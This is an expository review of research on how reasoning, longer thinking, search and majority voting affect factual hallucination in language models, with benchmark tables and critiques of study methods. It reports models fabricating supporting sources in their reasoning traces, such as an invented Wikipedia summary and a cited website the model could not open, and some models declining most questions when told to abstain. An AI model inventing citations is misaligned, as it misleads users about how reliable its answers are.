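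The 8B model's improvement on SimpleQA Verified looks odd. Its score rose from 4.6% to 9.0%, a gain of 44 questions out of 1,000, but on the full SimpleQA, which includes those questions, it gained only about 34 out of 4,326. Separate random samples and corrected answer keys may explain some of the discrepancy, but the doubling on the smaller set should be treated with caution.

The choice of training questions also favoured MARGO over thinking-only training. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B almost always got these questions right or almost always got them wrong. When all eight thinking answers to a question get the same score, none is above or below average, so the model learns nothing from them. MARGO avoids this problem by adding direct answers. With randomly chosen questions, MARGO's average was 22.9%, about the same as the untrained model's with thinking on. Ordinary training can also achieve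 more than the table suggests, since Ma and Hewitt used it to improve GPT-OSS-20B by ten points on TriviaQA.

It is also unclear whether MARGO works by penalizing bad thinking. The prompt determines the mode, so the model can't avoid the penalty by choosing not to think. Lowering the scores of all thinking answers to a question by the same amount doesn't favour one line of thought over another, and in this kind of training it has no effect on average. Another possible explanation is that rewarding correct direct answers makes the facts easier to recall in both modes, which share the same weights.

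### Why reasoning models differed in 2025

In 2025, the results reported for two well-known reasoning models seemed to conflict. According to the news site Candid.Technology, OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated 33% of the time in one evaluation, about twice as often as the earlier o1. DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 had improved on SimpleQA. Yao and colleagues found that R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without reasoning training.

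These results conflict less than they seem to. Since o1 was already a reasoning model, comparing it with o3 doesn't show what reasoning adds. OpenAI also found that o3 made more claims overall, so it made more correct claims as well as more incorrect ones. The R1 figures measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether its wrong answers became more or less common.

Yao and colleagues looked for an explanation in how developers train reasoning models. Some developers use both of the usual stages, examples and then reinforcement learning, while others skip one. The researchers compared twelve reasoning models with related models that did not reason, and found these changes in accuracy:

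| Training | Models | SimpleQA, points | TriviaQA, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Examples only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

All four models trained with both stages improved on both sets. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which Xiaomi trained with reinforcement learning only, dropped the most, from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.

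Some models that skipped a stage got stuck. When DeepMath-Zero, another model trained only with reinforcement learning, was trying to recall a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, it repeated "Life is a game of fear" and never gave an answer. Others ignored their own reasoning. One model decided, with some doubt, that Freddie Keppard had founded the Red Hot Peppers, and then answered "Fred Hager". (The key gives Keppard, although the band was in fact Jelly Roll Morton's.)

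Yao and colleagues found that 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on TriviaQA involved repetition and 4.3% didn't match the model's reasoning. Since the model got 65.6% of the questions wrong, these two problems affected at most about 12% of all questions. Its accuracy had fallen by 20 points, so the two problems can't explain the whole drop. A fall in accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination, because a model that repeats itself until it runs out of space loses accuracy without making a false claim.

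The researchers also measured how well each model's confidence matched its accuracy. They sampled ten answers per question and defined confidence as the share that agreed with the most common answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 in GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both training stages. In the three models that had skipped a stage, the gap grew by between 0.015 and 0.073.

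Yao and colleagues also concluded that models that skipped a training stage had lost some of their internal information about uncertainty, but their figures don't support this. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. Nine of the ten accuracy figures they report for the classifier are identical to the models' own scores on TriviaQA. One is 15.5%, far worse than guessing at random between "right" and "wrong". This looks like an error in the table.

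The main comparison has limits too. Yao and colleagues trained no models themselves, so the models differ in data and much else besides the training stages. They compared every model that skipped a stage with a base model, which has had no training as a chatbot, but they compared three of the four models with both stages with a chat model or the same model with thinking off. Some of the differences between the groups may therefore come from chat training. Yao and colleagues also didn't test o3, so its higher hallucination rate remains unexplained.

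Training a model to reason and letting it think before it answers can also have different effects. Yao and colleagues class the smaller Qwen3 models as trained on examples only. They found that Qwen3-14B was an average of 0.4 points less accurate than its base model across the two question sets. Yet Wang and colleagues found that switching thinking on made the same model 3.7 points more accurate on TriviaQA and also helped the three smaller models. Training may make some facts harder to recall, and thinking may then recover part of the loss. Users can only choose whether to switch thinking on, so comparing the same model with thinking on and off is more useful to them.

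### Figures for newer models

Developers still report hallucination rates in ways that are hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. The improvement was largest when the models reasoned very little, which suggests that it did not depend on longer thinking.

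Such a test may make a new model look more accurate than it is, because the test uses conversations in which older models made mistakes. A new model with a similar error rate but different mistakes would look better than the older ones. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test are much higher than in ordinary use.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The benchmark seems to measure misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities, since the announcement describes an evaluation of such claims and reports that Astra makes about a third as many as Sol. A low rate on such a test does not show that a model gets dates and birthplaces right.

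OpenAI also briefly changed the published figures, from 4.2% to 2% and from 12.2% to 9.4%, before restoring the original numbers. Forlini (2026) showed this using archived copies of the announcement in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy noted that the system card doesn't give the number of questions in the test.

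GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports that developers who tried GPT-6.2 noticed more hallucinations. This is weak evidence, since people trying a new model in their own work don't compare it with its predecessor on a fixed set of questions.

These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show how thinking affects any one model. Testing that requires a model that can run both with and without thinking, such as Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6.

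### Claims about a described world

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested both of these Claude models with thinking on and off. The prompt describes the situation each question is about, so the model doesn't have to recall facts from training. In one part of the test, that situation is a small grid of rooms with doors, objects and hazards such as fire and flooding. The program that runs the world also supplies the correct answers. Perceptual questions are about what is there now, and causal questions are about what will happen, such as which tiles will still be passable after the water rises.

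Thinking lowered the error rate on perceptual questions from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus 4.6. But it raised the error rate on causal questions from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. Over all the questions in the grid world, the error rate rose slightly with thinking on, from 7.2% to 7.7% for Sonnet and from 5.9% to 6.4% for Opus.

This result may seem surprising, since predicting a flood takes several steps and reading a description takes one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model can answer a perceptual question by rereading the prompt. A causal question requires it to imagine a series of future states, and a longer chain of thought gives it more opportunities to invent a false one.

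Written statements can mislead a model even when they are true. On one causal level, Opus 4.6 got 42.0% of the questions wrong when the world included an accurate notice board, and 28.4% wrong without it. A reasoning trace also adds written statements to what the model reads, so the two effects may be related, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

Thinking harmed the models' causal answers but not their answers in the other two parts of the test. In chess, the models had to predict the result of one or two moves. Thinking lowered Sonnet's error rate from 49% to 44% and Opus's from 50% to 48%, differences of only five and two answers out of about 100. Thinking helped much more when the models had to keep track of a long game without seeing the board, lowering Opus's error rate from 29.2% to 2.1%.

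The third part used records of command-line software tasks, with questions about the state of the computer's files and programs. Sonnet's overall accuracy rose from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% at the highest thinking setting, with gains on every type of question, including causal ones.

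## What longer thinking does to factual answers

Most of the comparisons so far are between answers given without thinking and answers given after the model's default amount of thinking. Developers can often choose how long a model thinks, but longer thinking takes more time and money. It often improves answers in mathematics. It may help less with facts, because once a model has listed every king of Nepal it can recall, another thousand words may add nothing.

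*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on closed-book questions at several lengths of thinking. It used 800 random questions from SimpleQA and all 824 from FRAMES. A later version added 600 questions from FACTS Parametric, a set based on what people commonly want to know, such as the "highest hockey stadium in india".

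They lengthened the thinking in three ways:

- **Effort settings.** OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini and gpt-oss-20b can think at low, medium or high effort. xAI's Grok-3 mini has only low and high.
- **Token budgets.** The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro between 256 and 2,048 thinking tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 between 1,024 and 4,096.
- **Adding "Wait".** Whenever one of two Qwen3 models or three small DeepSeek models tried to stop thinking, the software added the word "Wait", up to 12 times, and the model carried on.

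The prompt told most of the models to answer only when sure and to say "I don't know" otherwise. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then declined to answer more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers dropped the instruction for these two. They also told Claude to use its whole thinking budget. Because of these differences, it is safer to compare one model's results at different thinking lengths than to compare models with each other. A language model graded the answers. The researchers checked 300 of its grades by hand and disagreed with two.

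### Flat accuracy, more errors

For most models, longer thinking barely changed accuracy. o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy on each of the three sets stayed about the same. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points when its thinking nearly tripled, a difference that could easily be chance. On FRAMES, where the questions combine several facts, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained three to five points between low and medium effort. High effort more than doubled the length of their thinking again but didn't improve accuracy further.

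The two Gemini models were the exception, gaining over six points each on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but not when it rose again to 2,048. The smallest budgets were too small for them to finish thinking. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked the amount of the bond that released Jeffrey Epstein from jail in 2006, it was still planning how to find the answer when its 256 tokens ran out, and it answered "I don't know". With 512 tokens, it finished thinking and confidently gave a wrong amount.

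Wrong answers often became more common with longer thinking. On SimpleQA, the wrong-answer rate rose by about 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. These increases are far too large to be due to chance. The rate fell on all three sets for only two models, Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Grok-3 mini's rate fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's rate fell by over 12 points on SimpleQA but was still higher than that of other open models of similar size.

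### Willingness to answer

When accuracy stays flat and wrong answers rise by 25 points, abstentions must fall by about 25 points. These totals don't show what happened on individual questions. With longer thinking, the model might have lost many correct answers and gained just as many on other questions.

Zhao and colleagues looked at the questions that a model got wrong at one reasoning effort level but not at the other. Of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong only at high effort, it had declined to answer 95.0% at low effort and answered 5.0% correctly. On the other two question sets, it had declined over 85%. Grok-3 mini changed in the opposite direction. Of the SimpleQA questions it got wrong only at low effort, it declined 93.1% at high effort and answered 6.9% correctly.

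Longer thinking mainly changed how many questions the models attempted. Most of the extra errors were guesses at questions the model had previously declined, and most of the avoided errors became abstentions. The percentages slightly exaggerate this effect, because a model that gets few questions right at low effort has few right answers to lose.

GPT-5 shows what this means for a user. At low effort, it got 41.4% of the SimpleQA questions right and 14.9% wrong, and it declined the other 43.7%. The researchers also calculated an F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the questions attempted:

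F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*),

where *c*, *i* and *n* are the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. GPT-5's F-score stayed at about 52% at every effort level. For that to happen while wrong answers rose by 9 points, right answers must have risen by about 2. In other words, GPT-5 attempted about 11 more questions in every hundred and got roughly two of them right. At low effort, almost three-quarters of its answers had been right.

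A model's answers can therefore change even when its F-score stays flat. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *p* points, the extra thinking raises the total score only when *p* is below about 0.2. Someone checking a drug dose or a court date would set a higher penalty for wrong answers, so the extra thinking would make the model worse for them.

Wrong answers on SimpleQA became much more common without the invitation to say "I don't know", exceeding 70% for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 90% for Qwen3-8B. The accuracy of GPT-5 and o3-mini still hardly changed with longer thinking, which suggests that the extra thinking does little to help or harm recall.

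### How a guess hardens

One SimpleQA question is about the year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b mentioned a few possible years and then declined to answer. At high effort, it began with "maybe in 2005". It then produced, as if from memory, a sentence that named him a Fellow in that year, and cited the list of Fellows on the AAAI website, which it could not open. After repeating the year several more times, it wrote that it was "fairly sure" and answered 2005. The right answer is 1993. The trace also falsely stated that the AAAI chose its first Fellows in 2001, which would rule out 1993.

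In one FRAMES question, gpt-oss-20b had to name the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* had released ten years before it. At low effort, the model declined to answer. At high effort, it assumed that *Wonderlands* came out in 2024, chose a game from 2014 and answered "The Ark", after inventing a supporting Wikipedia summary. *Wonderlands* came out in 2022, so the game is *Borderlands 2*, from 2012, and the villain is Handsome Jack. At one point, the model wrote down both correct years and the right game, but then abandoned them.

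Zhao and colleagues see signs here of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. They also measured where the final wrong answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces. On SimpleQA, it first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. They concluded that wrong answers appear earlier and recur more often with longer thinking.

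The measurements are weaker evidence than the examples. High-effort traces were over eight times as long on average, so the wrong answer may appear later at high effort, counted in tokens. For example, an answer 45.7% of the way through a 100-token low-effort trace appears at token 46, while one 17.2% of the way through an 800-token high-effort trace appears at token 138. A longer trace also has more room for repetition. Since the researchers looked only at wrong answers, a right guess might harden in the same way. Showing that the invented support causes the errors would require removing it from the trace and letting the model finish.

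### The information ceiling

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why longer thinking should have limited benefits. It goes as follows:

1. Take a fact that can't be worked out from anything else, such as a stranger's birthday. All 365 dates are equally likely, and other people's birthdays provide no clue. Singling out one date takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits of information.
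2. Without search, the model's only source of information about the birthday is its weights, which don't change while it thinks.
3. The model produces its trace from the question and the weights, and its answer from the trace. Each step can lose information about the birthday but can't add any.
4. A model with little information about the birthday must therefore usually get it wrong, however long it thinks.

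Step 3 is an instance of the data-processing inequality. If *A* is the right answer, *M* the trained model, *T* the text it writes and *R* its final answer, then

I(*A*; *R*) ≤ I(*A*; *T*) ≤ I(*A*; *M*),

where I(*X*; *Y*) is the information, in bits, that *Y* carries about *X*. Step 4 uses a result called Fano's inequality. With *m* equally likely answers, it gives

accuracy ≤ (I(*A*; *M*) + 1) / log₂ *m*.

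If a model's weights contain no information about a person's birthday, its accuracy on that question can be at most 1/8.5, or about 12%. This limit is generous, since a blind guess would be right only 0.3% of the time. A model that attempts 80% of such questions must get at least 68% of the full set wrong (80% minus 12%). So if longer thinking leads a model to attempt questions about facts it never learned, it will make more errors.

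The proof is sound, but its ceiling on accuracy is the same whether the model answers directly, after a hundred tokens of thinking or after ten thousand. If the weights contain all 8.5 bits, the formula puts that ceiling above 100%, so it doesn't limit accuracy at all. The argument therefore can't show that a direct answer or a short trace already extracts all the information the model contains.

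The strongest models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* failed to recall many stored facts when they answered directly, and thinking recovered only some of them. Models' default thinking seems to miss facts that they could recall with training, because the training in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* improved recall even on new questions. If facts are as independent as birthdays, practice on some questions can't teach a model the answers to others, so the gain must come mostly from facts already in the weights. Trivia questions do overlap somewhat, so the training may also have taught the model a few of the answers.

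There are at least two possible explanations when accuracy stays flat as a model thinks longer. The model may not have stored the facts it still misses, or it may have stored them but think in a way that doesn't find them. Zhao and colleagues' proof is consistent with both.

### None, some and more

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues compare thinking with no thinking and also find that thinking usually helps. The table shows percentages of SimpleQA questions, without thinking and with a modest amount (roughly 200 to 600 tokens on average). The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

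| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 45 → 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 15 → 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 | 30 → 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 | 38 → 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 5 → 10 |
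| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 8 → 9 |

With longer thinking, GPT-5 gave twice as many right answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got many more questions right, but mainly because it attempted more. It gave almost two more wrong answers for every additional right one, and its attempts were hardly more reliable than before. Measured by accuracy alone, both models improved a lot. Claude's figures are harder to interpret because its prompt differed between the two modes.

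GPT-5 mini gave the fewest wrong answers at low thinking effort. Without thinking, it attempted nearly every question and got 82.4% wrong. Low effort cut this to 40.6%, mostly because the model began declining to answer some questions. At high effort, it attempted more questions than at low effort, and the share it got wrong rose by about 15 points.

The effect also depends on the task. Both Qwen3 models declined more SimpleQA questions with thinking on. But *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested whether models can spot false statements, and on one of its test sets, thinking made Qwen3 models less likely to answer "uncertain". They also caught more of the false statements in that set, so at least some of their added willingness to give a definite answer was justified. Zhao and colleagues leave the causes of these shifts to future work, but they mention as one possibility that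 training and benchmarks encourage guessing by giving no credit for "I don't know".

These results are consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps models recall facts. Gekhman and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, whereas Zhao and colleagues mainly compared some thinking with more. Gekhman and colleagues also found that filler text stopped helping beyond a certain length. They measured pass@k, which ignores wrong answers, while Zhao and colleagues graded one answer at a time and counted every error. A model can therefore become able to produce more facts and still give its users more wrong answers.

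To explain the overall pattern, Zhao and colleagues say that a modest amount of thinking is enough to retrieve the facts a model has stored, and that the remaining facts are missing or only weakly stored. This is plausible for the Qwen3 models, which got almost nothing right in either mode. It is less convincing for the strongest models, which still fail to recall many facts they have stored.

### Searching while thinking

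When a model works from memory, longer thinking can at most help it make better use of the information it already has. If the model can search, longer thinking can also give it new information, because it can read more documents.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find. In one, the model has to identify an animated film from the 1980s. The clues are that a 2023 article discussed the film's allegorical theme, and that the article's author has the same name as a winner of a certain architecture medal.

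Without search, nearly 20 times as much thinking left accuracy unchanged and raised the wrong-answer rate by more than ten points. With search, longer thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered the wrong-answer rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Abstentions fell from 42.2% to 39.0%, so the model reduced its errors by replacing wrong answers with right ones rather than by declining to answer more often.

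A model that works for longer can also run more searches, so the improvement in this experiment may come from the extra documents, from better reasoning about them, or from both.

For simple questions, search matters much more than reasoning. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. That is close to the maximum, since about 3% of the questions have errors. But a search version of GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't write a reasoning trace, had already reached 90%. GPT-5 with low-effort thinking and no search got 41.4% in Zhao and colleagues' sample.

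Search is less reliable when the answer is longer than a name or a date. Fan and colleagues built a test of 950 conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model wrote the follow-up questions, and the models had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then looked up the sources, reading the full text where necessary. (For programming, it checked instead whether the code used packages and functions that exist.)

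Claude Opus 4.5 made unsupported claims about 60% of the time without search and about 30% of the time with it. GPT-5.2 with thinking and search also made them about 30% of the time. Thinking lowered the rate, but more thinking effort did not reliably lower it further, much as in the closed-book tests. Errors also became more common as conversations went on, as models built on their earlier mistakes.

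The judge counted a claim as a hallucination if the cited source didn't exist or didn't support it. True claims with the wrong source were therefore counted, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the claims were false. The judge also makes mistakes. In a sample of more than 120 claims about research papers, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

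Even with search, models often cited a real and relevant source for a detail that the source didn't contain. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who clicks on such a citation will notice the error only by reading the paper.

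## Voting across several chains of thought

Instead of letting a model think for longer, a developer can have it answer the same question several times and take the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It has four steps:

1. The model writes several randomly sampled chains of thought for one question.
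2. A program extracts the final answer from each chain and ignores the rest.
3. The program counts how often each answer occurs.
4. It returns the most common answer.

One example question is whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the US. Google's PaLM answered yes when it always chose the most likely next token. In two randomly sampled chains of thought, it compared the city with Albany, New York, and correctly answered no. The population figures in those chains were slightly wrong, but only final answers count in the vote.

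The table shows PaLM's accuracy with one chain and with a vote, usually over 40 chains.

| Task | Question set | One chain | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Arithmetic | AQuA | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| Commonsense | StrategyQA | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| Factual | BoolQ | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| Factual | HotpotQA | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Voting helped on all six sets, but it helped much more in arithmetic. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and HotpotQA questions combine several facts, so neither shows whether voting helps a model recall a single name or date.

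### When the majority is right

Voting across several chains of thought makes a model more likely to give its most common answer, whether or not that answer is true. If a question has two possible answers and a model writes five independent chains, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If each chain has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 31.7% of the time. With 15 chains, the majority is right 78.7% of the time when each chain has a 60% chance, and 21.3% of the time when each has a 40% chance.

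When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes. If a model gives the right year 30% of the time and its wrong answers are spread over many other years, the right year will usually win.

A model's average accuracy doesn't show whether voting will help, because its chance of being right varies between questions. These three invented models all have an accuracy of 60% on two-way questions:

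| Chance of being right | One chain | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 68.3% |
| 90% on half the questions, 30% on the rest | 60% | 57.7% |
| 100% on six questions in ten, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% |

The last model always repeats the false claims it has learned. If one of these is that Jitari Malla was the tenth king of Nepal, all five chains will end with his name. The vote will then be unanimous, but the answer will be no more accurate than a single chain's.

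The effect of shared errors also has a formula. Suppose each of *N* voters is right with probability *p*, and ρ is the average correlation between any two of them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of voters who are right as

*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

When each of *N* chains of thought votes correctly with probability *p*, and the correctness of any two votes has correlation ρ, the variance of the share of correct votes depends on ρ. It shrinks towards zero as *N* grows if the votes are independent, but never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)ρ if ρ is positive. *N* correlated votes give the same variance as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones.

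Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this correlation among ten language models that judged other models' answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, they report an average of 0.21, which makes the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five.

### Voting on factual questions

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues tested votes of up to 15 chains on factual questions with five reasoning models. Accuracy hardly changed for most of them. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B gained about one point with five chains and nothing more with additional chains, and o3-mini gained almost nothing. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash improved steadily, by four points in total.

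However, all five models gave fewer wrong answers with 15 chains than with one. The wrong-answer rate fell by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the avoided errors became abstentions. Of the questions that GPT-5 mini got wrong with one chain but not with 15, it declined to answer 73.9% and answered 26.1% correctly. Qwen3-8B declined 96.7% of its avoided errors and answered 3.3% correctly. Gemini had the highest share answered correctly, at 43.9%.

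Voting can have this effect because "I don't know" counts as an answer. Suppose five of 15 chains answer "I don't know" and the other ten name seven different years, none more than three times. "I don't know" then wins, although two-thirds of the chains guessed. In contrast, longer thinking made GPT-5 mini give wrong answers more often. A user who prefers no answer to a wrong one may therefore do better with several short chains than with a single long chain.

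Voting can also discard right answers. For GPT-5 mini, wrong answers fell by a net 8 points, which implies that at least two questions in every hundred went from wrong to right. Accuracy rose by only about one point, so the vote must also have lost roughly one right answer per hundred questions.

Voting can lower accuracy on many hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a single chain with a vote of 64 chains from small models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for another. Overall accuracy didn't necessarily fall, because larger gains on other problems could outweigh these losses.

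Thinking changes how a model's wrong answers are distributed, which affects the vote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had two Qwen3 models answer 1,171 questions in mathematics, science and other academic subjects, eight times with thinking and eight times without. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. For example, if a model wrongly answers "2005" four times and "2008" twice, the chance is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 47%.

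Wrong answers to the same question matched more often with thinking on, for both models and on all five question sets. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the chance of a match rose from 59% to 77% for Qwen3-32B. The increase also appeared among questions that had at least two wrong answers in both modes, so it wasn't only because thinking left harder questions unsolved. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough of these questions to test, and a match was more likely with thinking on in all nine.

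Wrong answers that agree with each other are more likely to win a vote. But thinking also made errors rarer. The share of questions that the models got right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. Althoubi concludes that the two effects roughly cancel out. None of the five sets tests recall of isolated facts, so wrong answers about birthdays or birthplaces may follow a different pattern.

Giving more weight to confident answers doesn't solve the problem. Althoubi tested seven ways of doing so, across 280 combinations of method, model and question set, and none reliably beat a plain vote. In 2022, Wang and colleagues similarly found that weighting PaLM's answers by their probability gave 74.1% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote.

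### Votes among different models

Different models may have learned different falsehoods, so a vote among them could help where repeated answers from one model don't. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, examined questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake as Qwen on only 9.6% of them. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of different models can be more accurate than repeated samples from a single model that is as accurate as the panel's members, but only to the extent that the members' errors differ.

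Different models may make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. In a test on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

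The 87% and 9.6% figures conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different sets of questions. The legal test counts only questions that the models got wrong, and a multiple-choice question has few wrong options, so the models are likely to choose the same one. Tan and colleagues' figure also includes questions that the second model got right. The legal comparison also puts voting at a disadvantage, because weaker models' votes count as much as the best model's.

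### Agreement as a warning sign

Even if voting doesn't improve an answer, disagreement may show that the answer is unreliable. Consistency-based hallucination detection relies on this. One method, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates

−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. The result is zero when all the answers agree and highest when they all differ. A detector flags answers with high scores.

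Researchers usually measure detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored 0.92 when the model's wrong answers varied, but only 0.52 when all 15 samples repeated the same error.

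This failure is almost inevitable when all 15 answers are identical and wrong, since identical answers get the lowest possible suspicion score. Its practical importance depends on how often that happens. Tan and colleagues found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer in larger models, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. They sampled with little randomness, which makes repetition more likely, and they didn't test reasoning models.

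High agreement can therefore mislead. Althoubi cites Ding's finding that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from experiments that students on a graduate course ran separately, without recording the model version.

### Signals that weaken after reasoning

Other detectors use the probabilities of the model's tokens, its internal activity, or its stated confidence. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether these signals still work after a model has reasoned, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*. They began with multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the chosen option as the signal. The table shows AUROC without and with step-by-step reasoning.

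| Question set | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.86 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| MMLU | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.64 |

Both models became more accurate on all three sets, but their probabilities became a worse guide to which answers were wrong. This may be partly because reasoning corrected the errors that were easiest to detect. The remaining errors would then be harder to detect, even if the models were no more confident in them than before.

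Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors on three sets of factual questions and a set of news summaries. They used four models, three reasoning prompts and two ways of grading answers, which makes 768 comparisons. Detection got worse in 440 of them, or 57%. If reasoning made no difference, one would expect about half to get worse by chance. The counts for seven of the detectors, added up from their results, are:

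| Signal | Worse after reasoning, of 96 |
|---|---|
| The model's judgement of whether its samples support the answer | 68 |
| Sharpness of internal activity | 68 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the text is to the model) | 64 |
| Contradictions between samples | 56 |
| Hidden-state score | 53 |
| Spread of internal states across samples | 48 |
| Attention score | 41 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that consistency-based methods decline less and that methods based on a model's own judgement decline most. The counts support this only partly. The method that detects contradictions between samples got worse about as often as the average method. The eighth detector, which asks the model how certain it is, got worse in only 42 of 96 comparisons, a figure obtained by subtraction. These counts show how often detection got worse, but not by how much.

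Reasoning can hide an error. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, one model gave a wrong answer and wrote that it rested on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling produced the right film, *The Kentuckian*, in 3 of 15 answers in one test and 1 of 20 in another. That was too few to win a vote, but the disagreement among the answers was still a sign that the model might be wrong.

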